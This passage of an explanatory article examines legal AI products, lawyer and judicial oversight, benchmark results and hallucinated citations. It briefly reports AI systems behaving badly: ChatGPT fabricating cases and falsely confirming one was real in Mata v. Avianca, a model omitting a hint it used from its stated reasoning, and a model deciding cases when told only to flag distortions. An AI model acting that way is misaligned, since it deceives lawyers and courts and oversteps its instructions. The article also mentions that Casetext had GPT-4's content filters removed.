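The AI companies have since moved into law directly. Anthropic released a legal edition of Claude in May 2026, and Google released one of Gemini in August. OpenAI followed on 17 September with Astra for Law, a GPT-6 model set up for legal work, and Microsoft on 15 October with Copilot for Legal, which offers more than 20 legal skills and works inside Word. Ambrogi (2026) points out in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* that all four combine legal skills with connections to the specialist products lawyers already use. CoCounsel developed in the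 opposite direction, starting as a row of buttons, one for each skill, and later putting a chat box in front of them because users found it more natural.

The specialists can still cite their content as an advantage. While Arredondo was competing with Westlaw, he told customers they didn't need its editorial notes. After Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, he told The Geek in Review that the notes help tremendously and that Casetext would have spent ten years building a worse copy. He had an obvious reason to change his view, but the six-point lead on sources in the Vals AI test supports him, and those three products achieved it without Westlaw. A citator such as KeyCite, which relies on editors, is even harder to copy.

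Ease of checking is another advantage, though the tests barely measure it. Vals AI removed links to private databases before grading to keep graders from recognising products, so a tool got no credit for taking the lawyer straight to the right page. Specialists can also adjust the model's filters. Casetext had GPT-4's content filters removed because court records are full of violence and racism. A general model's filters can block much milder material, as in the 2026 Vals AI test, when the provider's content filter blocked Claude Sonnet 5's answer to a question about leased refrigerated trailers.

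The equal accuracy score counts against all this, as does the fact that the content is no longer confined to the specialists' own software. OpenAI launched Astra for Law with 26 plugins from legal companies, including Thomson Reuters. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists others, including CourtListener, a case law database from the non-profit Free Law Project, and a version of Clio's Vincent for OpenAI's Codex. If a lawyer can reach good case law and a citator from inside ChatGPT, the owner of the content still has something to sell, but a company that only builds software around it has much less.

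Joel Hron of Thomson Reuters argued in August 2025 that the leading AI labs would not spend time designing products around how lawyers check their work. In the same conversation, Arredondo was less sure that this gave the company a lasting advantage over them. He called competition from the labs the strongest pressure his team faced, and said lawyers should be very happy about it. Anthropic released a legal edition within nine months.

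The quality of the new editions is mostly unknown. Microsoft reports that early users kept about seven in ten of its suggested edits, but this measures how often lawyers accepted the edits, not whether they were correct. It released no independent benchmark results. GPT-6 Astra passed 39.42 percent of Vals AI's research questions, but Vals AI's ranking does not include Astra for Law. Firms can run their own comparisons, though Vals AI notes that only the largest can afford to try several products side by side. The solo lawyers for whom Casetext built its research service mostly have to rely on the vendors' claims.

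## Keeping lawyers and judges responsible

Even the best model in the Vals AI ranking fails more than four in ten hard research questions, so someone has to catch the errors. Arredondo considers this the lawyer's job. In April 2023 he told Stanford Law School that the technology "still requires attorney oversight" and was "not a robot lawyer".

### What oversight meant in practice

Casetext tried to make CoCounsel's work easy to check, mainly by linking each case to the real opinion. Arredondo told Cognitive Revolution that the danger was lawyers relying too heavily on output that looks finished. Joel Hron of Thomson Reuters later extended the idea on The Geek in Review. He said older software put buttons where users needed them, while AI software should help people quickly approve a step or redirect the model.

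That only helps a person who can recognise a mistake. Marlene Gebauer, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that junior lawyers do much of the research and may not know the field well enough. Arredondo replied that he would start them on an expert's treatise, which he thinks would orient them better than a chatbot's overview.

He also came to worry about how juniors will learn to supervise. When law firm partners told him that young lawyers learn from tedious work, he suspected them of defending their fees. He told The Geek in Review in 2024 that he changed his mind when he remembered his own long nights of document review, which had taught him how corporations work. If a model does that reading, firms will have to teach the same lessons another way, and he did not suggest how.

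Arredondo has only claimed that current AI models can't replace a lawyer. In early 2024 he said CoCounsel was not close, but he wouldn't rule out later systems. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Daniel Ho and Olivia Martin, 2026) describes a July 2025 test by the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued before the Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. It sometimes missed the point of a question, but he concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

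Better models weaken the argument that only a lawyer can do the work. The lawyer is still responsible for it, because a court can fine a lawyer or take away their licence but can't do either to a model.

### People without lawyers

Casetext decided early not to sell CoCounsel to people who represent themselves in court (pro se litigants). The law against practising without a licence was one issue, but Arredondo told Cognitive Revolution that he worried more about misleading people. A non-lawyer sees a memo that reads just like a lawyer's and thinks the job is done, without knowing of an exception that a lawyer might notice is missing.

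Labenz, his interviewer, gave the example of contracts from technology companies, which he pasted into Claude and ChatGPT. He was usually content to go ahead if neither flagged anything important. Arredondo replied that some clauses are unenforceable in some states, so the advice depends on where the person is. Someone who doesn't know that has no reason to ask about their state's law.

But Arredondo also thinks that helping people who can't afford lawyers is probably the most important thing language models will do in law. In 2023 he expected much of this help to come through lawyers, who could spend the time they saved on more clients or on the ones they already had. He admitted that large firms could afford uses of GPT-4 that were impractical for an ordinary person's lawyer, and compared this to the early days of electricity, when only Wall Street and Madison Avenue got street lamps.

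People without lawyers have started using AI anyway. Arredondo told LawNext in August 2026 that research suggested a double-digit increase in pro se filings, as AI makes court documents easier to produce. Casetext's refusal kept these people from trusting CoCounsel too much, but it left them with general chatbots, which he considered unfit for legal work. His reason for refusing is convincing when the customer could have hired a lawyer, but much weaker when the alternative is no advice. He has offered no evidence on how people without lawyers fare with a tool like CoCounsel, a chatbot or no help.

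### Existing duties and invented cases

Courts and state bars have asked Arredondo whether lawyers need new rules for AI. He told Cognitive Revolution that the existing rules, "if properly applied, get you 99% of the way there". Most states already require lawyers to keep up with technology, and every lawyer owes the court candour and should read a case before citing it. In early 2024 he preferred California's guidance, which applied existing duties to AI, to Florida's, which also covered how lawyers should bill for AI work.

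*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) supports him. In Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline, his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. When the court demanded copies of the cases, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He didn't need a new rule, because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing.

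Courts have struggled to write better rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed in 2023 that lawyers certify they had checked any AI-generated text, then dropped the plan in 2024. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the wider effort in late 2026 as held up by worries about burdening litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Officials were moving towards shelving it. Courts have therefore ended up close to the position Arredondo wanted, though partly because they couldn't agree on an alternative.

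The old rules have not stopped the filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, had counted more than 500 worldwide by November 2025. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which AI caused no trouble. But it shows that fines have not deterred everyone, and many of the entries involve people without lawyers, who have no licence to lose. In the 2026 *Farris* case, a lawyer's staff had used CoCounsel itself, which shows that using a professional tool doesn't guarantee that its output is properly checked. Arredondo's 99 percent may be a fair estimate of how much misconduct the rules cover, but it doesn't measure how often people follow them.

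The duties he lists also fall entirely on the customer, which is convenient for a vendor. When Labenz asked whether AI products should carry ordinary product liability, Arredondo replied that his work had focused on regulating lawyers.

### When people stop checking

The main objection to relying on human review is that people check less as a tool gets better. In an invented example, an older tool makes a serious error in 20 of every 100 memos, and a wary lawyer catches 90 percent of them, so two bad memos get through. A better tool makes serious errors in only five, but the lawyer trusts it more and catches 40 percent, so three get through. The finished work is worse because the decline in checking outweighs the improvement in the tool.

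Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect among management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They chose a business problem because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

The best experiment on legal work, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), is more encouraging. Schwarcz and colleagues had upper-level law students do six legal tasks, some with no AI, some with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and some with Vincent, which uses retrieval. Both tools raised productivity on most tasks, Vincent by 38 to 115 percent and o1-preview by 34 to 140 percent. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained somewhat more, which supports Arredondo's preference for retrieval.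 But students who know that researchers will grade them have a reason to stay alert, and the experiment can't show how carefully a busy lawyer reads AI-written memos after a couple hundred of them.

Careful checking also takes time. Suppose a memo takes six hours by hand and the tool writes it in ten minutes. A firm that counts on saving nearly six hours is assuming that nobody checks the memo. If the lawyer spends 20 minutes on each of its ten cases, the saving falls to two and a half hours. If the lawyer then spends another two and a half hours repeating the search to make sure no decision is missing, the tool saves no time.

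### Checks that run while a lawyer types

Arredondo replies that lawyers were never a perfect baseline. He joked in The Geek in Review that the profession has a Latin word, errata, for its own mistakes, and that California requires lawyers to have training on substance abuse. Lawyers also hand over confidential documents they should have withheld and refer to exhibits that don't exist. He wants to know how many such errors AI catches, as well as how many it makes.

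He proposes what he calls "ambient" AI, which would check a lawyer's writing in the background, as a spellchecker does, and appear only when something looks wrong. It would flag a misquoted or fabricated case as soon as it appears on the page, instead of waiting for somebody to upload the finished brief. Lawyers could easily overrule it and choose how often it interrupts them. In 2024 he had described to The Geek in Review a more demanding version that would read a brief alongside its exhibits and flag claims that the cases or testimony don't support.

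This would remove some of the burden, because an automatic check doesn't depend on a tired lawyer remembering to run it. Much of the technology exists, but the GPT-5 agent that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested still missed about one in six altered quotations and misused cases. A lawyer may take the absence of a flag as approval, and then nobody looks for the errors that the check missed.

In 2024 Arredondo argued that people should keep writing for themselves, telling Cognitive Revolution that "we can't spell anymore because the red squiggly line will bring us home". The following year he used the spellchecker as his model for legal AI, but losing the habit of reading cases would harm a lawyer far more than forgetting how to spell.

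### The writing he would keep human

Arredondo admits to a romantic view of writing. He believes that people think as they write, so a lawyer or judge who starts from a model's draft skips part of the thinking. He would let AI draft declarations and other supporting documents but wants people to write the arguments.

Arredondo worries most about appellate opinions, because they create precedent that lower courts must follow. In the 2024 interview, he imagined AI writing the briefs for both sides and a judge putting those briefs into AI to get an opinion, with "some oversight" along the way. Although everyone involved would have reviewed something, nobody would have worked through the problem from the beginning. He fears the law would lose the originality that lets it change.

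He used to feel the same about trial judges, but after talking to some of them he decided that they badly needed help. He reasons that their rulings don't bind later courts, so a different balance may be right. That makes sense for the development of the law, but it is less comforting to a parent in a custody dispute, who may never get another ruling. Greg Lambert, the other host of The Geek in Review, mentioned in the same conversation that a judge had just withdrawn a decision because of a hallucination nobody had caught.

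Arredondo's former employer, Thomson Reuters, is less cautious. It markets CoCounsel to courts "at every level" and promises that the tool's first drafts will save each user up to 200 hours a year on initial drafting and review. The examples it gives are orders, motions and memos, not appellate opinions.

He has also said that a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can inspect, may be unfit for some uses, though he didn't name them. A model's printed reasoning doesn't solve this. He cited Anthropic experiments in which a model used a hint to solve a problem and then left the hint out of its explanation. He also said that when he told a model to report distortions without deciding the case, it sometimes decided the case anyway.

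Arredondo pointed out that people used remedies long before they understood them, because they could see whether a rash went away. No one can test a court ruling that way, so the losing side can only examine the judge's reasons. If a model produced the result in some other way, an appeal would examine reasons that didn't lead to the ruling.

### Building for judges at Clio

Since 31 August 2026, Arredondo has had to turn these views into products. Clio plans a separate product line for courts, which must meet a standard he calls "judiciary grade". In its announcement, Clio says such technology must protect judges' independence and impartiality and meet rigorous standards for transparency, security and the integrity of decisions. The announcement doesn't include a test a court could use to tell whether a product qualifies.

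Arredondo told LawNext that tools for lawyers don't suit judges, who shouldn't have to navigate past features for depositions and mergers. Appeals courts, trial courts and magistrate judges who handle disputes over evidence also have different needs from one another, and some state judges share a clerk or have none. These are good reasons for a different layout, but they hardly require a new standard. Courts had adopted Casetext's Parallel Search on their own, even though the company built it for litigators.

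Judicial independence is a better reason. An advocate wants the best case for one side, while a judge has to weigh both. Clio says more than 400,000 legal professionals use its platform, and some of them will argue before judges who use its software. Courts will need to know that no lawyer's private files can influence what the judge sees.

Arredondo wants to start with the volume of court documents. He estimates that about three billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) reach court dockets on a single Monday. Clio Docket, the company's collection of court filings, gives him real material to build and test with. Asked whether he was developing AI to replace judges, he said "absolutely not". He then added that he didn't see it "fully replacing judges", which leaves room for replacing part of their work.

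In September Clio hired Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, as General Manager, Judiciary. She will lead commercial strategy while Arredondo directs the product, according to Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026). LawNext's *Bridget McCormack, the former jurist who led innovation* (2026) reports that she came from the American Arbitration Association, which launched an AI Arbitrator while she led it. Arredondo had predicted more AI arbitration in 2024, imagining that both sides would agree to let software decide a narrow kind of dispute, perhaps with an appeal to a human. A defendant in court hasn't agreed to that, so her arbitration experience will only partly carry over.

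Clio has announced the people but apparently not yet a product for courts. At its annual conference in October, it introduced a document management system, a business phone system and an AI assistant, and said it had bought Page, which monitors legislation. In *Lawyers often slow to adopt new tech because they ‘ask hard questions’*, Mach (2026) mentions no product for courts.

Ho also worked on the 2024 Stanford test of legal research tools. He and Martin want the courts to take charge of testing. They call judges' current AI options unsatisfactory and propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for trying out the leading models. Arredondo plans to talk to users, build something and keep improving it. The two approaches are compatible if Clio lets courts run its software through their own tests before they buy it.
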